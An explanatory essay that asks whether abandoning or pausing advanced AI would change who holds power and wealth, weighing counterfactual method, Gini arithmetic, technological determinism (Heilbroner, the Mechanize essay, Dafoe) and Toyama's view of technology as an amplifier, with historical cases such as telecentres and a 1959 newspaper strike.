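# Would giving up advanced AI change who holds power and wealth in the long run?

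## What is being asked, and how power and inequality are measured

Advanced AI means AI systems that can do at least most of the work people do. Much of the argument over whether to build it is about danger, but part is about who would end up with wealth and power. That part rests on the counterfactual claim that giving up advanced AI would change who holds power and wealth in the long run, or spread them more evenly, compared with what will happen otherwise.

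The claim raises two separate questions. The first is whether humanity could agree to forgo advanced AI and keep to the agreement. The second is whether power and inequality would then turn out differently. The political scientist Jack Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, makes the same distinction using the American presidential election of 2000. A few ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president, so a Gore presidency is easy to imagine. It is much harder to know whether he would have stayed out of Iraq. Frank Harvey studied the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers in detail and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war as well. Giving up advanced AI would be harder to bring about than a Gore victory, and it too might leave the outcome unchanged.

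### What giving up AI could mean

The phrase "giving up AI" was clearer before AI came into wide use. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI when the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, came out in February 2026. The phrase can now mean stopping the training of more capable models for some years, permanently banning superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field), or withdrawing the systems that people already use.

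Training a model means feeding it very large amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts its "weights", the strengths of the connections between its simple processing units, so that it makes fewer mistakes. Training a leading system takes specialised staff and many specialised chips, and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a model means using the finished weights to compute an answer to a user's request. This also takes chips, and it takes more computing if the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

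According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in AI have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from extra computing when the system is used. A halt that covered only the biggest training runs would therefore slow AI progress but not stop it. A ban on superintelligence would still allow systems that do most office work about as well as people do, and those systems would affect wages even if nothing more capable followed.

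Withdrawal is the most drastic of these decisions and the hardest to carry out. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own machines. But some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. To withdraw it, governments would have to target the copies on private computers or the chips that run them.

Most of what follows concerns the first two decisions, which roughly match current proposals for a pause or a ban. "Abandonment" here means a collective, lasting decision not to build advanced AI. Its narrowest form is a permanent ban on superintelligence alone. A "pause" is the same decision for a limited time.

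### Power and inequality

A person or group has power to the extent that it can make others comply, and holds that power securely to the extent that others cannot take it away. A prime minister may command an army and still lose office at the next election. The owner of a family firm commands far fewer people, but none of them can vote the owner out. The question is therefore both who would give orders, with or without AI, and whether voters, soldiers, employees or shareholders could still remove them. No single number measures both, so comparing two societies means looking at their armies, courts, elections and company boards case by case.

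Inequality is easier to put a number on. It means how unevenly income or wealth is spread, and it has two parts, the gaps between people in the same country and the gaps between countries. Our World in Data's *Income inequality* describes both as very large. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. It compares the typical gap between people with the average income. For two people with incomes x₁ and x₂ the formula is

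G = |x₁ − x₂| / (2(x₁ + x₂))

With incomes of 10 and 2, the gap is 8 and the total is 12, so G = 8/24, or 0.33. If both incomes double, to 20 and 4, the gap and the total double too, so G = 16/48, which is still 0.33. The Gini coefficient measures shares of income, and those haven't changed. A technology such as AI could therefore make everyone twice as rich without changing the coefficient. But the richer person could then outspend the poorer one by 16 instead of 8, which might matter a good deal in a contest for power.

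The two-person formula cannot go above 0.5, even when one person has everything. With n people, the maximum is (n − 1)/n, which is almost 1 for a whole country. Some textbooks rescale the measure so that the maximum is always 1. CORE Econ's *Unit 5 The rules of the game* does this by averaging the gaps over distinct pairs of people, so even in a group of three, one person holding all the income gives exactly 1. This version gives 0.67 for incomes of 10 and 2. For populations of millions, the two versions give nearly the same result.

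The same arithmetic shows why inequality within countries and inequality between them need separate attention. Suppose everyone in one country earns 10 and everyone in another country of equal size earns 2. Each country has a Gini coefficient of 0, but the two combined have a Gini coefficient of 0.33. Giving up AI could narrow the gaps inside the countries that lead in it and widen the gap between them and the rest, or do the reverse, and a single figure for the world would not separate these changes.

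Our World in Data's *What is the Gini coefficient?* points out that any such summary also contains judgments about what should count most. The coefficient doesn't show who is rich and who is poor, which matters for this question. If the person with 10 and the person with 2 change places, it stays at 0.33, even though one is now much poorer and the other much richer. A world without advanced AI could therefore be just as unequal as a world with it and have entirely different people at the top. The data also differ between countries, with some figures measuring income after taxes and benefits and others measuring consumption. Neither measures wealth, which needs its own coefficient.

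### The expected effect of trying

Nobody can choose abandonment outright. Governments can only try for it, and the attempt may fail. Let p be the chance that abandonment holds, D the difference it makes to power or inequality if it does, and F the effect of an attempt that fails, with D and F both measured against a world in which nobody tried. Then

expected effect = p × D + (1 − p) × F

F need not be zero. For instance, states that kept to an agreement might fall behind states that cheated, and end up weaker than if they had never signed.

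As an invented example, suppose abandonment has a 20% chance of holding, would lower the world's Gini coefficient by 0.10 if it held (D = −0.10), and would raise it by 0.03 if it collapsed (F = +0.03). The expected effect is 0.2 × (−0.10) + 0.8 × 0.03 = +0.004, so the attempt slightly increases inequality on average, even though success would reduce it by a lot. With these values of D and F, trying lowers expected inequality only if the chance of success is above about 23%. People describing the world they want or fear tend to argue only about D, which leaves out both the chance of success and F.

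The formula simplifies in two ways. First, an agreement might hold for five years or for fifty, so p depends on how long it must last to count as holding. For a pause, that is only the agreed term. Second, p and D are not independent. An abandonment with a high chance of holding would probably need inspectors, control over chips and states strong enough to punish cheats, and a world with all of these already has a particular distribution of power.

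### How to judge a what-if

Many historians distrust counterfactuals, partly because it is easy to invent ones that suit you. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six tests to make this harder. A counterfactual should clearly specify the change and its supposed effect. The assumptions linking them should be compatible with one another and with the change. It should rewrite as little of the known history as possible. It should be consistent with well-established theory, and with well-established statistical regularities. Finally, it should yield predictions that someone can check against other, real cases.

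They wrote with the past in mind, but their tests apply almost as well to the future. Levy says that predictions made today will later be historical counterfactuals, and that both run into the same difficulties.

The test of clarity is harder to meet than it sounds, because the answer to a what-if question can depend on how the change came about. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, the philosopher Virmajoki (2020) considers whether he would have eaten bread for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. He would have if his children had finished the oatmeal, but not if he had skipped the shopping, because then there would have been no bread either. His answer is that one can usually stipulate that the oatmeal is missing and hold the rest of the kitchen fixed. That works less well for advanced AI, because who holds power and wealth would depend in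 large part on why the AI was missing. A world could lack it because of a treaty with inspectors, because a war had wrecked the chip factories, or because the public refused to use it, and it is hard to see how those three worlds could have the same people in charge.

The assumptions in a counterfactual must be compatible with one another, and a famous argument about railroads has been criticized for failing this test. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railroads, in part because other inventions, including the car, would have come sooner. Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars fifty years early would surely have been able to build railroads. Anyone who assumes that a world without advanced AI would make up the loss with equally powerful inventions must similarly explain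 why the same ingenuity would not produce advanced AI.

Abandonment does worst on the minimal-rewrite test, which favors scenarios that change as little else as possible. Levy notes that changes to a political system, or to the international structure of power or wealth, rarely pass this test, because such structures develop gradually and changing their origins would change a great deal else. A two-year pause is a modest departure from the present, but a permanent ban supposes a different relationship between the great powers. Virmajoki holds that a far-fetched change can still be informative, but there are few real cases to compare a permanent ban with, so conclusions about it deserve less confidence.

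Richard Ned Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, thinks the established theory that Tetlock and Belkin ask for does not exist. He writes that fifty years of intensive research on behaviour have given history and most of the social sciences no established laws. Levy accepts contested theories, so long as they fit the evidence and each other. On that looser standard, the last test matters most. A claim that hierarchy does or doesn't depend on technology should hold in societies that have actually existed, which is why archaeology and economic history are relevant to AI.

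Long-run effects are also hard to predict because most detailed stories about society a century after abandoning advanced AI depend on a chain of uncertain steps. Lebow gives a deliberately extravagant example in which, had Mozart lived to 65, he would have founded a new style, others would have imitated it, romanticism would have stayed marginal, nationalism would have been milder, and there would have been no world war. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance, the whole chain has a chance of about 3%. But multiplying the chances this way is right only if every step is necessary. A result that can be reached by many routes can be likely even if each route is unlikely, so it is easier to defend the claim that some steep hierarchy would form than a claim about which one.

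History can also return to its old course after a change. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker, whose work Lebow discusses, think the Spanish Armada could easily have landed an army in 1588 and that Spain would then almost certainly have conquered England. But they also think England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon, under Philip II's much less capable successor. Abandoning AI could likewise fail to change the long-run outcome in two ways. The agreement might break down and AI arrive late, which lowers p. Or the agreement might last while the same people gain wealth and power by other means, in which case p is high and D is close to zero.

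### Four views

People who agree on every technical question can still assign very different values to p and D. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, found this in a related dispute over whether human-level AI will transform society at all. The two camps disagreed less about the machines than about how technological change works over long periods of history. There are four main positions on abandonment.

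Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic, that it shapes society more than society shapes it, or both. Anyone who holds the first of these views will put p near zero. The amplification view is that technology multiplies the intentions and capacities people and institutions already have, so D depends on what those people and institutions were like beforehand. Social shaping is the view that the form and effects of a technology result from choices and conflicts among social groups, so both p and D remain open until those conflicts are resolved. Others hold that advanced AI would itself change who has power, and for them D is large.

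## The view that AI will come and reshape society whatever is decided

The strongest form of technological determinism holds that technologies arrive in a fixed order and that a society's technology determines how it is organised. Karl Marx made the second claim in 1847, when he wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to that remark.

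A determinist who accepts both claims thinks that giving up advanced AI would change almost everything, but that nobody can do it. If technology settles how a society is organised, D is large, and if technologies arrive in a fixed order, p is close to zero.

### Mills, lords and managers

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) believed that technology follows a single path, on which the steam-mill comes only after the hand-mill and nuclear power only after electricity. He knew of no empirical studies of this, so he offered what he called suggestive evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Most inventions are small steps beyond what came before, and nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500. Scientists also seem willing to predict the general state of technology 25 or even 50 years ahead. This last argument is the weakest, since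 scientists can be willing to predict and still be wrong, and Heilbroner himself cites a catalogue of embarrassing forecasts in a footnote.

His better arguments were about what an invention needs. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but an engine that does useful work needs large iron cylinders with accurate bores, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Making such cylinders requires a metalworking trade, a machine-tool industry, and enough accumulated capital to support these specialised firms, all of which take a long time to build up. Advanced AI similarly depends on chip factories, power grids and decades of digitised text.

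This shows that metalworking had to come before the steam-mill, but not that a society with metalworking had to build one. Heilbroner limited his claim to societies interested in developing productive technology, and a world that had abandoned advanced AI would no longer be interested in developing that particular technology. His argument explains why nobody could have built today's AI in 1950, but it doesn't establish whether people who can build something must do so.

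Heilbroner was more cautious about Marx's lords and capitalists. A technology needs a certain kind of workforce and supervision. Late medieval craftsmen could work at home and mostly set their own hours, whereas the steam-mill needed less skilled workers who came to the factory and kept to the machine's timetable under managers. But the Soviet Union had much the same industrial technology as the capitalist countries and called itself socialist. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He forecast that computers would likewise bring the technician and the bureaucrat, but said nobody could tell whether they would work under a capitalist or a commissar.

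Under Heilbroner's "soft determinism" (a phrase he borrowed from William James), one could predict that an economy run by AI will need many data centres and few clerks, but not who will own the data centres. That is a large gap, because much inequality comes from ownership.

A further problem with Marx's own example is that feudal lords seem to have already been in place and to have favoured the mill that suited them. The sociologist MacKenzie cites the historian Marc Bloch, whose work suggests that lords tried to suppress hand-mills because it was easier to collect dues from peasants at central water-mills.

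### The Mechanize essay

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest recent case for determinism about AI. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy and sells AI developers simulated tasks for training agents (AI systems that carry out work on their own). The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. They therefore have a reason to want readers to believe the argument, though this doesn't make it wrong.

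They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Like Heilbroner, they start from the idea that inventions have prerequisites, as telescopes had to wait until people could grind lenses. They add that once the prerequisites exist, somebody makes the invention soon afterwards, and often several people do. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both had jet engines running in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom they quote, held that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science and that only discoveries made once need explaining. For AI, they estimate that enough computing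 power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. They also point to similarities between the Aztecs and the Spaniards who conquered them.

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can delay or regulate a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages but can't forgo it. They accept that restraint is easy when a substitute works about as well at nearly the same price. Countries could turn away from nuclear power, for example, because they still had coal, gas and dams. The relevant cases, they say, are technologies with no good substitute, such as nuclear weapons. They exclude human cloning because any advantage from it would take decades to appear. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth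 century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet.

AI is then the extreme case, because in principle a machine can do any task. They expect AI that does whole jobs to outcompete AI that only helps people work, and they use cleaning as an example. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in every room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They argue that the same holds for nearly every job, so countries that decline full automation will fall far behind, and the only real choice is whether to hurry it along or wait for someone else to do so. They also argue briefly that full automation is desirable because it would bring medical cures and material abundance, but this is a separate claim.

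### Competition

Economic incentives explain why a company would pursue a profitable technology, but they don't fully explain why a whole society couldn't turn down the profits. In a 2015 paper, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that could explain this. He discussed it again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, by which time he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

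Dafoe complains that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of abuse, and that it covers several different ideas. One, which he calls technological politics, is that people can build their political aims into physical things, as the planners of Paris did with straight boulevards that let cavalry reach a riot quickly. Another, technological momentum, is that large systems become hard to leave, as the car has in American cities that spread out around it. Other writers, such as Langdon Winner, stress that new technologies have unintended consequences. The most ambitious idea is that some trends over centuries, such as growing energy use and faster transport, seem to continue whatever particular people want. Momentum would make AI harder to give up as more businesses reorganise around it. But the long trends are the main difficulty for abandonment, because they suggest that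 a society that gave up AI would sooner or later return to it.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that scholars who study the daily work of inventors and engineers tend to find people arguing and choosing, while those who study whole civilisations tend to find something closer to determinism. He compares this to an imaginary science of waves in which some scientists explain the movement of water by wind and others by thrown stones. Then someone notices that all over the world the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The other scientists would be wrong to dismiss this pattern just because nobody can yet explain how the Moon pulls on the sea. Someone should still look for the mechanism, and Dafoe's candidate for long-run social trends is military-economic competition, the pressure by which groups that adopt a useful technology displace or convert groups that don't.

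On this view, a community is at first free to ignore a new technology or use it however it likes. But any way of living needs resources to continue and spread, so sooner or later the community must compete with others for trade, land and capital. It may also face war, even after generations of peace. If one group uses the technology in a way that makes it richer or stronger, the others must eventually copy it or lose their resources to it. Dafoe accepts the old objection to determinism, that technology merely opens a door, but says that competition forces people through it.

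This usually happens without anyone losing a war, because leaders see the danger coming. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes. Their foresight would explain why close-up studies miss the pressure. A historian reading a ministry's files finds officials who believe in modernisation, and may never see the foreign threat that made their belief useful. As Dafoe recognises, this also makes the theory harder to test, since one can just as well say that the belief, rather than the threat, caused the modernisation.

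His British example, taken from the historian Thomas Hughes, is electricity. Britain had many small power stations under local control, which Hughes thought suited British ideas about democracy but cost more than a single large system would have. The country accepted the extra cost until war made it excessive, and then built a national grid. (Dafoe says in the interview that this was the Second World War, but in his 2015 paper he gives the First, which fits the 1926 law that set up the grid.) So a political preference survived for decades despite an economic disadvantage, until the small scale of the system gave way. Parliament still decided who would own the system. It put the grid under a public board, nationalised the whole industry in 1948 and began to sell it off in 1990, and no technical change to the network forced any of these decisions.

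There is statistical evidence for the mechanism too. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad followed the spread of twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries and about 200 years. Countries adopted them faster when power was spread among more states, and slower when a few states held most of it. They argue that new technology always threatens somebody at home, who lobbies against it, and that governments overrule the lobby when they are more afraid of other countries. This supports Dafoe, but it also means that the pressure varies with world politics. Since the study measures how fast existing technologies spread, it doesn't show whether a calmer world would have left any of them uninvented.

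Competition between states may determine which kinds of state survive as well as which technologies they use, and so how equal societies can be. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI replaces them, summarises an argument by MacInnes and colleagues. They think a technology that looks beneficial can leave people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive, because under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". If AI favours states that don't need their citizens' work, a country that prefers equality might have to give up equality to survive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the rivalry that would drive this. No authority stands above states, so each looks after its own strength, and AI could add to that strength by automating labour and by giving one military a decisive lead over the others.

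### Abandonment as delay

If all this is right, a permanent ban is a pause of unknown length. Suppose an agreement has the same chance h of collapsing in every year. The chance that it survives for n years is then

(1 − h)ⁿ

If the agreement has a 5% chance of failing each year, it has a slightly less than even chance of surviving 14 years and about a 0.6% chance of surviving a century. Cutting the yearly risk to 1% raises the chance of surviving a century to 37%, but the chance of surviving 500 years is still below 1%. With any constant risk, however small, the chance of survival approaches zero as the horizon gets longer. Once the agreement failed, the people whom AI would have made powerful, or people much like them, would become powerful after all.

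The risk doesn't have to be constant, though, and a lot depends on whether it rises or falls. If h starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth of its value each year, as the ban becomes normal and inspectors learn their job, the chance that the agreement never collapses is about 60%. So a determinist can't just assume that the agreement will eventually collapse, and needs some reason why the danger would persist.

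Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the basic ideas behind neural networks existed well before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap, any PhD student can try things out, and someone will probably find what works. If chips kept improving under a ban, inspectors who began by watching a few companies might end up having to watch thousands of small laboratories. That is an argument for including chips in the ban. A determinist who thinks this broader ban would also fail has to claim that cheaper computing is inevitable too, but computing gets cheaper because companies spend enormous sums on a small number of very visible factories.

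Some critics of the Mechanize essay argue that the risk would fall over time. They say the essay treats humanity's present inability to act together as permanent, when people could build better ways to coordinate, perhaps using AI. Determinists answer that a civilisation that can steer itself might take a century or more to develop, and advanced AI is arriving much sooner. So a short ban would have to hold under roughly the institutions that exist now.

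### What the examples can support

Multiple discovery is the determinists' best-known evidence, and it is good evidence for a fairly narrow claim, that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention. Suppose ten teams are working on an invention and each has an independent 20% chance of succeeding within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Without one of the teams, it is still 87%. Similarly, without Bell the world would have had the telephone at about the same time, because Gray was working on it too. But a ban acts on all the inventors at once. If it cut every team's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one succeeds would fall to 18%. The smelters, jets and telephones all appeared when nobody was trying to prevent them, so they don't show how well a ban would work.

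Multiple discovery leaves open who will own an invention. The patent office recorded Bell's telephone application as the fifth of the day and Gray's papers as the thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent. The telephone was coming anyway, but its ownership depended on patent law and perhaps on a few hours. Ownership affects who ends up with wealth at least as much as the date of invention does.

The argument also has a selection problem, because nobody can list the things that people could have invented but never did. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply to the Mechanize essay, gives the example of Roman concrete, which builders lost for nearly two thousand years. If the Romans had never made it, nobody would know that anything was missing. He adds that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts. A determinist can answer that everyone has carts and good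 concrete now, but Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because any technology that people haven't adopted could still come later.

He makes the same objection to the test of substitutes. If people give a technology up, determinists can say that it never offered a decisive advantage, and if they adopt it, that it did. The objection is fair if determinists judge the advantage only after the event. But they could decide beforehand to ask how large the advantage is, how soon it arrives and what else would do the job, and then check their answers against what people did. AI would offer a large advantage soon and have few substitutes, so the theory predicts that people will not give it up, which could prove wrong.

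The three historical failures in the essay are less like a ban on advanced AI than they look. In each case, some authority was trying to keep an existing technology (printing, textile machinery or encryption) away from people who wanted it. In the machinery and encryption cases, a single country was acting against the interests of the rest. None involved every capable country agreeing not to build something in the first place. In Dafoe's mechanism, competitive pressure comes from the first group that adopts, so a binding agreement that kept any group from adopting would remove most of the pressure. Such an agreement might not need many members at first. Milner and Solstad note that seven countries did about 84% of the world's research and development in 1995. The list would look different today, with China near the top, but it is still short.

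Determinists have a strong reply, that the reward for cheating grows as more countries keep to the agreement. A country that builds advanced AI alongside five rivals gains a small advantage over them, but one that builds it while everyone else abstains might gain a lead that nobody can close. An agreement therefore has to remove the opportunity to cheat as well as the desire, and determinists doubt that any agreement could.

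Drago thinks people can also steer technology by developing a substitute themselves. Renewable energy was once far too expensive to compete with coal, but governments subsidised it, costs fell as production grew, and it now competes on price. Determinists can accept this, since people switched once the cheap alternative existed. But that alternative became cheap partly because governments chose to subsidise it, so people have a good deal more influence over technology's course than the image of the stream allows.

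It is much less clear whether advanced AI could have such a substitute. Drago hopes for tools that make workers more productive, personal models that work only for their user, and very capable systems confined to narrow fields. He expects these to improve faster than full automation because they have more customers and quicker feedback. He also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds such personal models. He based part of his case on the clumsiness of agents in 2025, and that part is weaker now that agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He doesn't claim to have shown that assistance can keep up with full automation, only that the Mechanize founders can't guarantee their outcome either. The room-cleaning argument seems to me the hardest part of their essay to answer, at least for work that a human would only slow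 down.

The Mechanize founders say that automation is inevitable but that its timing is not fixed, so they can consistently want to speed it up and make money from it. This answers one of Drago's objections. He asks why people who believe that automation is inevitable would need to recruit anyone for it, and compares them to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history and wrote a pamphlet to bring it about.

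He makes a stronger case by citing an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize has since argued that most people would still live well, through government transfers, investments or charity. Both could be true, but then who is rich and who is poor would depend almost entirely on taxes, property and votes. The essay gives no reason to think that those are already settled.

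### If AI comes anyway

Someone can accept most of the determinist picture and still think that the decision matters. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller claims to be more of a technodeterminist than most people, because the way a society produces things predicts much of its character. Growing rice takes shared irrigation, for instance, while a family can grow wheat alone. But Keller also argues that societies don't always end up where technology pushes them, and the Amish and the king of Thailand are still around. Keller compares this to the water that stays in lakes, or in glaciers that have been frozen for over a million years, instead of flowing down to the valley floor.

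Such exceptions survive partly because stronger neighbours leave them alone, so they offer limited comfort to a country in an arms race. Keller's better argument is that the way an inevitable change happens can affect who holds power afterwards. Britain was always going to lose its empire, which had become too expensive for so small a country to run, but the end of its rule left Canada, Australia and India with very different distributions of power. Canada and Australia got their independence slowly and peacefully, while in India it came with millions of people displaced and hundreds of thousands dead, and India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

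Delay would also do harm. Keller worries about the children who will die if progress slows, expects resistance to self-driving cars to lead to deaths, and doesn't want the United States to stop alone. The same people would end up in charge regardless of the delay only if technology alone determined the social order, and neither Heilbroner nor Keller believes that. If the laws, owners and governments in place when AI arrives affect who gains from it, then even a ban that collapsed after twenty years could change the distribution of power for a long time afterwards. That change could be for the worse if the delay benefited whoever was preparing to break the ban.

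## The view that technology amplifies the institutions it enters

If existing institutions affect who gains from AI, AI might mostly give powerful people more of what they already have. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama holds this view about technology in general. He co-founded Microsoft's research laboratory in India in 2005 and worked there on at least 50 projects to help poor communities. He said in a talk at MIT that the technology worked but that very often the project had no impact at scale (Miller, 2015, *Kentaro Toyama*).

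Toyama set out his explanation in 2011 in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*. He argues that technology multiplies people's existing ability to do what they already want to do. He applies this to the American argument about guns, agreeing with the gun lobby that somebody has to want to shoot and with its opponents that a gun lets that person do far more harm. He thinks the same is true of institutions, so software can help a competent health service vaccinate more children but can't make a corrupt government honest.

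### Multiplying and adding

Toyama says that technology multiplies people's capacities rather than adding a fixed amount to them. Suppose two people have capacities of 10 and 2, and their incomes are proportional to capacity. If a technology added 5 to each capacity, they would have 15 and 7. The gap would still be 8, but the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.33 to 0.18. People who expect the internet to reduce inequality have something like this in mind. If the technology multiplied both capacities by 1.5, they would have 15 and 3. The gap would grow from 8 to 12, and the Gini coefficient would stay at 0.33.

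So relative inequality rises only if the multiplier is larger for the more capable person. With multipliers of 1.5 and 1.1, the two people end up with 15 and 2.2, and the Gini coefficient rises to 0.37. In general, if the capacities are x₁ and x₂, with x₁ the larger, and the multipliers are m₁ and m₂, then

new ratio of incomes = (m₁/m₂) × (x₁/x₂)

which is higher than the old ratio only if m₁ is greater than m₂.

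Toyama claims that technology makes the rich proportionately richer, which multiplication alone doesn't explain. He attributes their larger gains to differences in access, capacity and motivation. Access differs because someone who can't afford a technology has a multiplier of 1, and because companies design for customers with money. For example, Africa has an estimated 2,000 or more languages, but almost all the software used there is in European languages.

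To illustrate the role of capacity, Toyama imagines giving a university researcher and a very poor farmer the same internet-connected computer and asking each to raise as much money for charity as possible in 24 hours. The researcher would win easily, thanks to education, confidence and contacts, but would probably win without the computer too. The computer widens the ratio between the amounts they raise only if it increases the researcher's total by a larger percentage. That is likely if the farmer can't read the language of most websites, but the researcher's greater capacity alone doesn't imply it.

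Motivation is the most awkward of the three, and Toyama treats it carefully. Development workers who brought computers to villages were surprised that people used them for films and games rather than language lessons or accounting courses. He points out that well-paid office workers don't use their phones at home to get career advice either. A farmer whose harvest has always depended more on pests and weather than on hard work has also learned that effort changes little.

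If technology multiplies what is already there, it also has no effect where there is nothing to multiply, and it does harm where people's intentions are harmful. Toyama can therefore explain why the same device helps in one place and hurts in another, which is difficult for anyone who thinks the device is good or bad in itself.

### Telecentres

His main example is the telecentre, a kind of internet café that governments, charities and companies opened in poor areas to speed up development. Enthusiasts expected distance education, telemedicine and less corruption, and one paper suggested that telecentres could double incomes in rural villages. There were several calls in India for a telecentre in each of the country's 640,000 villages. A few telecentres did very well. One saved a farmer more than a hundred dollars by putting him on a video call with an expert who rescued his okra crop. The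 operator of another tripled his income by opening a computer training centre. But a telecentre in a typical rural area cost over $100 a month to run, most couldn't earn that much, and many closed within months or years.

All three differences appeared even though the telecentres were meant to help the poor. In Indian villages, operators tended to set up in the busy, upper-caste area, which kept lower-caste villagers out. The customers were often educated young men, because few other people could use a PC or read the European languages that dominated the web. Most customers wanted entertainment. The telecentres that lasted nearly always had a devoted charity or a gifted entrepreneur behind them, and Toyama concludes that a capable, motivated person was the best predictor of success.

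Toyama contrasts this with American public libraries, where free computers seem to help people, especially those on low incomes. He attributes the difference to better basic education and stronger institutions. The comparison is weak evidence because the United States and rural India differ in so many other ways, and he admits that the telecentre research itself was not very rigorous.

### Politics, schools and newspapers

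Toyama built on earlier work about richer countries. In *Real-Time Politics*, Agre (2002) argued that institutions such as parties and legislatures give people goals and familiar ways of pursuing them, and that people use a new technology to pursue the same goals harder. For instance, the people who read most about politics online already cared about politics. Agre therefore thought it was a mistake to ask for "the effect" of the internet on politics. He also discussed a large 1982 study of computing in American local governments, in which Danziger and colleagues found that local political contests shaped the design of the computer systems, and that on the whole this left the existing distribution of power in place.

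But Agre allowed for bigger changes than this suggests, because institutions contain conflicting forces and technology doesn't amplify them all equally. Cheap opinion research helps both candidates find the few voters in the middle, which makes elections closer. The American presidential election of 2000 was so close that the errors of old voting machines caused a crisis. The same research helps a party that controls redistricting to create safe seats. In congressional elections this second effect outweighed the first, and few districts stayed competitive.

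Unequal amplification can change who wins a close contest, but it will seldom overturn a steep hierarchy. Suppose two opposed groups have strengths of 10 and 9, and a technology multiplies the first by 1.2 and the second by 1.5. They end up with 12 and 13.5, so the weaker group overtakes the stronger. If they start at 10 and 2, the weaker group overtakes only if its multiplier is more than five times the stronger group's.

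Research on schools bears more directly on inequality. Warschauer, Knobel and Stone (2004), in *Technology and Equity in Schooling*, studied 64 classrooms in eight Californian high schools, five in poorer areas and three in richer ones. The schools had similar numbers of computers per student, but the richer ones ran them more smoothly and gave teachers more help. One teacher at a poorer school spent a year in a classroom with an internet connection but no computer, then moved to one with a computer but no connection. In the poorer schools, 84% of the students surveyed had a computer at home, but their teachers assumed only about half did and so avoided setting homework that needed one. Warschauer says in UCI News' *Rethinking the Digital Divide* that a dysfunctional school remains dysfunctional after computers are installed.

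Warschauer and colleagues concluded that the computers amplified existing inequality. Their evidence supports unequal use better than it supports a growing gap, because they relied mainly on observation, interviews and questionnaires during a single school year and had no earlier period without computers for comparison.

Toyama's third source does measure a gap over time. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed that when the media cover a subject more, educated people learn about it faster than others, so the knowledge gap grows. In one of their examples, the share of Americans who believed people would reach the Moon rose between 1949 and 1965 from under 20% to over 80% among those who had been to college, but only to 38% among those with a grade-school education. Other things besides the media also changed in those sixteen years,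 and Tichenor and colleagues did not measure coverage directly.

They also looked at what happens when a technology goes away. Such evidence is rare in this literature and is the closest it has to a test of abandonment. In 1959 a researcher gave an eleven-question current events test in a town whose newspapers had been on strike for a week and in a nearby town whose paper was still publishing.

| Average correct answers | High school | College | Gap |
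|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers on strike | 4.07 | 4.51 | 0.44 |
| Newspaper publishing | 4.38 | 5.46 | 1.08 |

The gap was less than half as large in the town without newspapers. Both groups scored lower there, but the difference was about three times as large among the college-educated (0.95 points against 0.31), who still scored higher than the other group. The amplification view predicts this pattern when a technology is withdrawn. But nobody had tested the two towns before the strike, and the town with a newspaper was smaller, less industrial and generally better off, so Tichenor and colleagues treat the result as tentative. A week is also a very short time, and people who rely on newspapers would presumably find other sources if the strike went on.

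### What abandonment would remove

On the amplification view, giving up advanced AI would remove only the inequality that AI had added. It would not change who is rich, who is poor, or why. In the worked example, two people have 10 and 2 without the technology and 15 and 2.2 with it. Abandonment lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.37 to 0.33, so D is −0.04, but the person with 10 still has better schooling and contacts. Toyama said at MIT that the United States is not focused on eliminating poverty and that no amount of technology would change this. By the same logic, giving up technology would not change it either.

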